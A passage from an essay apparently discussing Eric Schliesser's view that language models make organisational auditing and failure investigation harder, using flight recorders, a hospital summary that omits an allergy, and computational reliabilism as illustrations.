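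He therefore thinks language models make an old problem worse rather than create a new kind. Organisations use them to replace steps that somebody could previously follow, including some in the offices that are supposed to check other people's work. He thinks this explains why judges have been so critical of mistakes from language models, since people depend on courts to establish what is true.

Another reader objected that a ruler can send an auditor to ask the officials what they did, whereas no auditor can find out how a language model arrived at its output. This overstates the difference, because officials forget and lie, and researchers can already use attribution graphs to answer some questions about a model. Schliesser did not rule out that the internal steps of language models might become easier to audit. For now, an auditor would usually learn more from a cooperative official than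 from examining a model.

The difference matters most when something goes wrong. Engineers learn from failures by working backwards from the damage to its cause. Aircraft carry flight recorders for this purpose, and investigators may reassemble the wreckage in a hangar. George Smith, a philosopher who also worked as a specialist in turbine failures, noted that even when investigators cannot identify the cause of a crash, they may guard against a factor because they cannot rule it out.

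Schliesser points out that language models have no equivalent of a flight recorder, and fears that they will make such investigations much harder. Suppose a hospital uses a language model to summarise patients' records, and a patient receives the wrong drug because the summary left out an allergy. Investigators can establish that the summary contributed to the mistake, but they may not be able to tell whether the omission was caused by the wording of the instructions, something else in the record or a peculiarity of the model.

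This is also a problem for computational reliabilism, which counts a history of failures as a source of knowledge. If nobody knows why a system failed, its users can lower their estimate of how often it is right, but they do not learn which cases to avoid. Symons and Alvarado see a similar difficulty in Google Flu Trends, a system that estimated the spread of influenza from internet searches, because it was unclear where its limitations came from.

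Investigators of a language model have one advantage over crash investigators. If the hospital has kept the exact version of the model, its settings and all of its input, they can repeat the failure as often as they like. They can remove one sentence of the record at a time and see when the allergy reappears in the summary. This may show which sentence led the model to omit the allergy, but not why the model responded to it that way. The method also works only if the hospital and the company stored all of this before anyone knew it would be needed.
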